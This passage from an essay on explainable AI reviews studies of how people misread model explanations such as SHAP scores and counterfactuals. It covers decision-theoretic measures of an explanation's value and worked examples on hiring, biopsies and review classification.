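Causal wording may be one reason people confuse the model with the world. Tešić and Hahn cite psychological research suggesting that people use counterfactuals to express causes. If a runner loses a race because a painkiller made her tired, people are more likely to blame the painkiller when they know that she could have taken one without that side effect. A sentence that begins "If Tom had owned an office plant" may also lead people to think about causes. But the first experiment compared counterfactuals with no explanation, so it can't show whether the counterfactual wording was responsible. A list of importance scores might have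 had the same effect. The idea that words such as "influence" in a paper's title mislead scientists is also a conjecture.

People may also feel that they understand more than they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people tend to give high ratings to their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, then lower those ratings after trying to explain in detail how the devices work. They called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports that other researchers have used this illusion to argue that simple explanations of single predictions make people overestimate their understanding of a model.

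The 11 data scientists who were confident but missed most of the problems fit this account. The larger survey fits it less well, because people who were more confident that they understood the charts also tended to read them more accurately (correlation 0.49). Neither result shows that people think they understand the world because they feel they understand the model, though that seems plausible.

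Xuan and colleagues partly blame the explanations. They interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a curve showing how one applicant's score would change with one feature. They mostly read the explanations correctly, but when they wanted information that an explanation didn't contain, they often made up an assumption about how it worked and derived an answer from that. For example, some judged a feature's importance from the curve. With only nine participants, the study can't establish how common this reasoning is.

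The evidence is strongest that people's beliefs move further towards an explanation when it agrees with what they already believed. In the property study, experts moved their beliefs towards an explanation about 50 per cent more when it agreed with them on whether a feature raised or lowered the price. For beliefs they had held with high confidence, they moved about three times as much when it agreed. In the investment game, LIME gave almost no importance to agreeableness, the trait that people had relied on most. They relied on it 45 per cent less while they could see LIME's scores, and returned to their old habit afterwards.

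In the experiments, people learned selectively from explanations. Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias and say that a rational person would give an explanation the same weight whether or not she agreed with it. That standard is too strict if she doesn't know how reliable the system is. An expert who is sure that balconies raise prices, and sees that a model treats them as a drawback, has some reason to doubt the model. How much of the selective learning is bias depends on how good people's reasons were for their earlier beliefs.

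### How often does the confusion do harm?

Nobody can calculate this from these studies, because none of them followed decisions in a hospital, a bank or a government office. Tom is fictional, and the survey participants who wanted to deploy a faulty model couldn't. In the investment game, people who had seen explanations later made somewhat worse choices than those who had seen only predictions. But in Chemnitz, the experts' estimates were not significantly further from the actual prices, even though the explanations had clearly affected them.

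Haufe and colleagues say that people who use explanations to decide what to change typically assume that the change will affect the real outcome as well as the prediction. They mention intensive-care research that looks for possible treatment targets, such as medications. A drug that doctors give mostly to the sickest patients may get a score that makes it look harmful, just as asthma looked protective, and a doctor who withholds it for that reason could harm her patients. But for that harm to occur, someone would have to misread the score, act on it and meet no objection from colleagues, and the experiments measure only the first of these steps.

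Bauer and colleagues worry about discrimination. If a hiring system's explanations sometimes show that being a woman counted against an applicant, recruiters who believe that women are less productive may feel confirmed, while those who disagree ignore the explanation. The two groups' views would then drift further apart. The property study makes this plausible, but it concerned flats, not hiring.

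### Warnings and other remedies

Tešić and Hahn ran two experiments with 364 participants in total. In the second, they warned people that AI systems capture correlations and not necessarily causes. The warning reduced the effect of the counterfactuals on people's causal beliefs. This is encouraging because such a warning is easy to give, and it lends some support to the cautions in the fertility and weight-loss papers. However, a participant who reads a warning during a short task may pay more attention to it than a doctor who finds one in the discussion section of a paper.

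Giving people more explanations is less promising. Xuan and colleagues let their nine interviewees use a dashboard with several kinds of explanation, and a chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question. Neither reliably corrected misunderstandings that people had already formed. A person who has misread a curve can get a correct list of important features and still think she read the curve correctly.

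They therefore built a chatbot to address this mistake. If someone asks for information that the current explanation can't provide, the chatbot points this out, explains why the inference doesn't follow, and then offers an explanation that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions, both for feature importance and for the curves.

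The chatbot's explanations are all about the model, though. It can correct a user who thinks that a feature with a negative score must be increased to get a better result. But no SHAP score, counterfactual or curve can show whether paying off a debt would make that user more likely to repay the next one. The chatbot would help most by saying so, but the study did not test whether this would stop users from drawing conclusions about repayment anyway.

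## How can the purpose be stated and tested before a method is chosen?

People get warnings and chatbots when they already have an explanation that doesn't answer their question. Several researchers have proposed procedures for deciding what question an explanation should answer before anyone picks a method such as SHAP scores, a counterfactual or a sparse autoencoder.

In an early proposal, *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguished three levels of evaluation. An application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation on people doing the real task, such as doctors deciding whom to admit. A human-grounded evaluation tests it on people doing a simpler task. A functionally grounded evaluation measures a formal property without involving people, such as how closely a surrogate imitates a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers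 to match their claims to the type of evidence they had, so someone who has measured only how closely a surrogate imitates a model can't claim that the surrogate helps doctors. But researchers can follow this rule without saying what the doctors want to know. An experiment with real doctors and the pneumonia model would count as application-grounded even if half of the doctors took "asthma lowers the risk" as a statement about the model and the other half took it as a statement about patients.

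Freiesleben and König derive the test of an explanation from its purpose. If an explanation is meant for debugging, researchers should study whether it helps developers debug their models. If it is meant to reveal something about the data-generating process, researchers can use a simulation to measure how accurately it recovers facts they built in. Freiesleben and König also ask researchers to specify what is being explained (the explanandum), what explains it (the explanans) and how the two are linked. Finally, they want every new method to come with instructions for interpreting high, negative and near-zero values and for recognizing when another method would be better. Writing such instructions for SHAP would take some care, because in a linear model an interventional score of zero can mean either that the model ignores the feature or that it relies on the feature heavily and this person's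 value happens to be average.

Haufe and colleagues propose six steps:

1. Find out what information the people involved need.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements.
3. Design a method that meets the requirements.
4. Analyse the method mathematically.
5. Test it on data for which the right answers are known.
6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

They object to the usual practice of inventing an algorithm and then demonstrating it on selected datasets, because the algorithm may succeed on those datasets by coincidence. Stating the problem first can also save work. Karimi and colleagues learned how much causal knowledge recourse requires by first stating recourse as a formal problem. A team that began with the software could have spent a long time tuning it without learning this.

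*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) describes a way to keep records for an explanation. An analyst first fixes the audience, the context and the question, including its type (such as "why" or "how to"), its target and the comparison it involves. The analyst then records the source, assumptions and limits of each claim in the explanation, and marks a claim as unresolved while it lacks necessary evidence. For example, a program may have recorded exactly how it found a counterfactual, meaning a change to a loan application that would get it approved. The counterfactual is still an incomplete answer to "How can I get the loan?" if nobody has checked whether the applicant could make that change. These records show where evidence is missing, but Zhong acknowledges that they don't show that an explanation is faithful or that anybody understands it.

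### Six questions about a hiring model

The procedures overlap enough to boil down to six questions, which Haufe and colleagues' hiring model with a weight on sex can illustrate. The numbers below are invented. An employer predicts the performance rating that each applicant would get after a year:

predicted rating = test score − 10 if the applicant is a woman

The employer invites everyone with a predicted rating of at least 60. If a man and a woman both score 65 on the test, the model predicts 65 for him and 55 for her, and only he gets an invitation.

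The deduction could have arisen because the test overstates women's ability, perhaps by rewarding a skill the job doesn't need, or because supervisors have underrated women in the past. Suppose that in either case men and women do the job equally well, with an average quality of 60.

| Average for men / women | Test overstates women's ability | Supervisors underrate women |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 60 / 70 | 60 / 60 |
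| Recorded rating | 60 / 60 | 60 / 50 |
| Model's prediction | 60 / 60 | 60 / 50 |
| Prediction without the deduction | 60 / 70 | 60 / 60 |

If the test is at fault, sex is a suppressor variable, and deleting the deduction would make the predictions for women 10 points too high. If the supervisors are at fault, the model has learned their prejudice, and deleting the deduction would make the predictions match the quality of women's work. The formula is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell which is true by studying it.

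A regulator who enforces a rule of equal treatment and an employer who wonders whether to delete the deduction would answer the six questions differently:

| Question | Regulator | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| What will someone do with the answer? | Allow or forbid the model | Keep the deduction, delete it or replace the ratings |
| What needs explaining? | One applicant's prediction | Why women's ratings are lower than their test scores suggest |
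| Compared with what? | The same application with the other sex entered | Men with the same test score |
| Which facts from outside the model does the answer need? | The legal rule | Test scores and ratings by sex, and a measure of work that doesn't come from supervisors |
| What is the simplest way to find out? | Change the entry and run the model again | Compare the averages |
| What would show that a method has failed? | It misses a deduction that someone has planted in a test model | It gives the same answer whichever cause is at work |

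The regulator can answer her question without an attribution method, by changing one entry and seeing 55 become 65. The employer can compare average test scores, which are 70 for women if the test is at fault and 60 if the supervisors are. But the records would look the same whether supervisors underrate women or rate them correctly because women at this firm really do worse work. A method with the Statistical Association Property couldn't distinguish these cases either, since sex is associated with the recorded rating in both. The employer would need something like work samples graded by people who don't know who produced them.

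Filling in the last row beforehand would have ruled out any method that uses only the formula. Otherwise, the employer might have commissioned a faithful report on the 10-point deduction and removed the deduction because of that report.

### Actions, states and utility

Guo and colleagues turn the purpose of an explanation into a calculation, using statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Researchers who propose a method would have to describe the decision it should improve, as follows:

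- the *actions* a that someone can choose from;
- the *states* s that the world may be in, one of which is true, although the person doesn't know which;
- the *utility* u(a, s), a number for how good each action is in each state;
- the probability of each state.

In Guo and colleagues' medical example, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy on a patient who may have a disease. Performing a biopsy has a utility of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not performing one has a fixed utility between 0 and 1. Suppose this fixed utility is 0.5 and 40 per cent of patients have the disease.

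A doctor who knows nothing about individual patients has to treat them all alike. If she performs a biopsy on everyone, her average utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. If she performs none, it is 0.5, which is the best she can do without more information. A doctor who always knew the truth would perform a biopsy on exactly the patients with the disease, for an average utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. An explanation can therefore raise a doctor's average utility to at most 0.2 above what she could achieve knowing nothing about individual patients.

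In general, the best blind choice earns

R_∅ = max over a of E[u(a, s)]

and the best use of the features X earns

R_X = E[ max over a of E[u(a, s) | X] ]

In the second formula, the doctor may choose a different action for each patient, because the maximum comes after she has seen the features. Guo and colleagues call the difference R_X − R_∅ the *theoretic value of explanation*.

Real features seldom reveal the truth, so this value is usually lower than the value of perfect knowledge. Suppose the doctor has a scan that is positive for 80 per cent of patients with the disease and 20 per cent of those without it. Of 100 patients, 32 are true positives and 12 are false positives. A patient with a positive scan has a 32/44 = 73 per cent chance of having the disease, so the doctor performs a biopsy. The other 56 patients each have a 14 per cent chance, so she does not biopsy them. Her average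 utility is 0.32 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.6, which lowers the ceiling from 0.2 to 0.1.

This ceiling limits gains over the best blind choice, but a doctor may start below that choice. A doctor who biopsies everyone scores 0.4. If an explanation got her to use the scan well, she would score 0.6, a gain of twice the theoretic value. Guo and colleagues allow for this, and propose the calculation as a check before an expensive experiment, because there is little reason to expect explanations to help if even perfect use of the features barely beats treating everyone alike.

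They also propose checking what people already know. Suppose R_H is the score an ideal reasoner could achieve using only people's unaided judgements, and R_HX is the score she could achieve using both those judgements and the features. Then R_HX − R_H is the most that the features could add. Guo and colleagues calculated both values for house prices. Knowing a house's year of construction, number of bedrooms and building material reduced an ideal reasoner's average percentage error by 24.2 points compared with knowing only the general distribution of prices. If she already had a person's estimate of the price, the same facts reduced the error by only 9 points. Researchers would run an experiment only after these checks, to measure the *behavioural value*, which is how much better people decide with the explanation than without it.

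R_X is hard to estimate from records. If every patient's scan is unique, each scan occurs with only one outcome, so an ideal reasoner who has seen the records appears to know every outcome for certain. Guo and colleagues avoid this by sorting similar cases into groups and checking that the groups predict about as well on other cases. But a participant in an experiment usually sees the original scan, which may contain more information than its group, so she could in principle beat the estimated ceiling. Guo and colleagues recommend showing participants the grouped versions too.

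The same arithmetic gives the value of an explanation of the hiring model. Suppose the employer considers the two causes of the deduction equally likely, and that a right decision about deleting it has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. Without more information, the employer's best choice has an expected utility of 0.5. A perfectly faithful report that the model deducts 10 points from women leaves the two causes equally likely, so the expected utility stays at 0.5 and the report has no value for this decision. The average test scores, by contrast, raise the expected utility to 1. For the regulator, the unknown is whether the model uses sex at all, and the report shows that it does.

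### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues prove that someone who makes perfect use of the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them:

R with features, prediction and explanation = R with features and prediction

Suppose a program highlights part of a scan. If the same scan and prediction always produce the same highlight, then the patients with this scan, prediction and highlight are the same patients as those with this scan and prediction. The same proportion of them have the disease, so the highlight can't change the ideal reasoner's estimate of the probability of disease. In symbols, if z = E(x, ŷ), then p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ), where x is the features, ŷ the prediction, z the explanation and s whether the patient has the disease. For the same reason, she gains nothing from the prediction if she has all the features the model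 used.

The proof assumes that she knows how features, predictions and outcomes are related in the population, and that thinking takes no effort. Human doctors meet neither condition. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reasoner who might benefit from an explanation. One interprets the features poorly, and may find a list of important features easier to use than a full record. The other has the right beliefs but acts on them erratically. An explanation might help her judge when the prediction is right, by letting her compare the highlighted features with those she would have used herself. This rule of thumb is risky because a good model may rely on a suppressor, such as age, that she would not have used.

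Someone who knows nothing about how the features or predictions relate to the outcome has no grounds for judging an explanation. She can benefit only from one that contains information about the outcome, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

The proof also assumes that the explanation is a function of the features and the prediction. This is reasonable when the model is fixed and the unknown is a patient's disease, but not when the unknown is the model itself. Suppose two language models continue a harmless prompt with the same words, but only one of them learned from abusive comments. An ideal reasoner can't tell them apart from the text, but an internal feature for insults might be active in only one. She could then learn something new from an explanation that draws on the network's internals. So the proof is not an argument against looking inside networks to find out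 what they have learned.

### Results with people and with a simulated judge

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to data from earlier experiments. One, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan (2019), asked people to tell genuine reviews from deceptive ones. The explanations were heatmaps highlighting ten words with large weights in the model, heatmaps highlighting ten words chosen at random, and examples of similar reviews. The framework measures the gain from an explanation against people who made the same judgements without it.

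| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Heatmap of important words | 0.10 |
| Similar reviews | 0.08 |
| Heatmap of random words | 0.07 |

The second dataset came from an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people judged whether reviews were positive or negative. An expert wrote some of the explanations and programs produced others, but the gains were about zero.

The last test was a small audit. Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, and gave each test prompt to one of them at random. The task was to identify the model from the prompt and its continuation. The explanations described the most active units in a sparse autoencoder, and they raised accuracy by up to 0.04.

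Guo and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-14B, make the judgements in this audit instead of people, and the same model had written the descriptions of the units. They also told Qwen3-14B that it was a security analyst examining a model for toxicity, but only when they gave it the descriptions. Some of the gain may therefore come from this introduction, and the result is weak evidence about what a human auditor would learn.

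### Highlighting random words

Random words contain no information about the model's reasons, but the group that saw them highlighted still had 70 per cent of the gain seen with the real heatmap. If highlighting itself helped both groups equally, at most 0.03 of the 0.10 gain came from what the real heatmap showed about the model. Without the random version, researchers would have credited the method with the whole 0.10.

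Guo and colleagues don't say why random highlights help. People may read highlighted reviews more carefully, or they may find a prediction more convincing when it comes with any explanation, whatever the explanation contains, as with the placebic information that Gilpin and colleagues describe.

Persuasion alone can produce such gains when the model is more accurate than the people. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 reviews, and people follow it 60 per cent of the time, whether or not it is right. They are correct about 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 reviews. If random highlights make them follow it 72 per cent of the time, they are correct about 0.72 × 80 + 0.28 × 20 = 63, so their accuracy rises by 0.07. But on the 20 reviews the model gets wrong, they make 14 mistakes instead of 12. An explanation that helped them judge the model would have reduced those mistakes.

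Researchers can distinguish these effects by reporting people's accuracy separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. If a company only wants more correct decisions, the persuasion may be good enough, although following the model every time would give it 80 correct decisions. If a person's job is to catch the model's errors, persuasion makes them worse at it, so average accuracy can't be the only goal when the purpose is oversight. The experiment also needs a random explanation as a control.

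### The meta-analysis of people and AI

Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of decisions that people make with AI, which they describe as covering 370 studies. That meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments from 74 papers. The 370 refers to effect sizes, each a measured difference between groups, and many experiments contributed several.

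On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64 standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23). The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In the same researchers' experiment on pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

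Whether people saw an explanation made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations. That suggestion goes further than their evidence, because the experiments they compared differed in many other ways and the results varied widely. An explanation that helps with one kind of decision and hurts with another would also look useless on average. The finding does show that we can't assume adding an explanation will improve a decision.

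A reanalysis of the same 74 papers suggests that telling participants the right answer after each case may matter. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that only ten papers included such feedback. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

| Participants saw | Effect sizes | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
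|---|---|---|
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (95 per cent interval −0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

This fits Guo and colleagues' point that an explanation is useless to someone who can't judge it. Feedback lets people learn when to follow the model. But the interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and none of the experiments varied the feedback. Papers that provided it may have differed in other ways, although the pattern kept its direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for the other recorded differences one at a time. Many real decisions also offer little feedback; a lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

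### Utilities that nobody knows

The decision framework needs numbers that people often can't supply. Guo and colleagues have used two sets of utilities for the biopsy. Under the first, given above, a doctor should perform one if the chance of disease is above 50 per cent. The second assigns −100 to a needless biopsy, −10 to leaving the patient alone and 0 to a biopsy that finds the disease, so she should perform one only if the chance is above 90 per cent. The positive scan puts the chance at 73 per cent, which would change her decision under the first set but not the second. An explanation of the scan could therefore have some value or none, depending on the utilities.

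Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the value for a range of utilities and reporting the lowest. Suppose doctors agree only that leaving a patient alone is worth between 0.3 and 0.6. With the scan, the theoretic value is 0.088 at 0.3, rises to 0.144 at 0.4, and falls to 0.056 at 0.6, so it is at least 0.056. But the formula in the paper lets the threshold for acting range from 0 to 1. At 0, acting is the best choice whatever the information shows, so the lowest value is always zero. The calculation helps only if people first agree which utilities are reasonable.

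### Formal goals that miss the point

A precise goal may also be the wrong one. Both sets of biopsy utilities give the same value to leaving a patient alone whether or not he has the disease, which few patients would accept. Lowering the utility of missing a disease from 0.5 to 0 changes the best blind choice from performing no biopsies to performing one on everybody. Performing none now gives an expected utility of only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, while performing one on everybody gives 0.4. Perfect knowledge still gives 0.7, so the ceiling rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

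Guo and colleagues' formula for recourse has a similar gap. It scores advice by the squared difference between the prediction a person wants and the one she gets after following it. Advising a patient to take cough drops before she enters the hospital would score perfectly if it got her the prediction she wanted, because the formula leaves out whether she still has the disease and how much effort the advice takes. Their formula for choosing a model's features also has the wrong sign, presumably by mistake, so it would reward the least accurate model.

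Writing the purpose as a formula makes slips like these easier to find than they would be in a phrase such as "builds trust". But Haufe and colleagues admit that nobody can readily prove a formalisation correct by formal means. They recommend that specialists from different fields develop it with the people who will use the explanation. For the hiring model, that would mean asking both the employer and women who had applied what they wanted to know.

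### Purposes without a payoff

An explanation can serve purposes other than improving decisions. A reader of Jessica Hullman's blog post about the framework argues that subjecting someone to a black box is at least a small violation of respect for persons, a principle of American research ethics, and that an explanation might reduce the harm. He imagines a program that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. The advice is accurate because the physics department mistreats women. Some students who learned this might enrol out of indignation. Their decision would be worse by the program's measure, but that measure leaves out the values they were acting on.

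Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases in which the decision problem is badly specified. She adds that the vaguer papers on explanation don't seem to explore such cases, and that their goals are unclear even where a measurable goal exists. Both points are right. Respect is a reason to give the student an explanation, but a researcher who claims that a heatmap improves diagnosis should still test that claim.

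Contesting a decision fits the framework only in part. One can describe a rejected applicant as choosing whether to appeal without knowing whether her record contains a mistake. An explanation of which entries counted then has value because she can check them. But if only one refusal in 200 rested on a mistake, the average value of explanations would be small, and a lender could use that as an argument for giving none. The right in European law to learn how an automated decision was made doesn't depend on how many appeals succeed.

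Another reader of the post points out that a radiologist may have to answer for her decisions in court, and may reasonably refuse to use a black box that is more accurate than she is. She may start using it if an explanation lets her review its output. An experiment that gives every participant the tool can't detect this benefit, because the participants don't choose whether to use it.

One can still define failure in advance for such purposes. A lender could give some applicants explanations based on records that contain one wrong entry and count how many applicants find the error. A hospital could ask patients whether an explanation let them raise an objection they would not otherwise have had.
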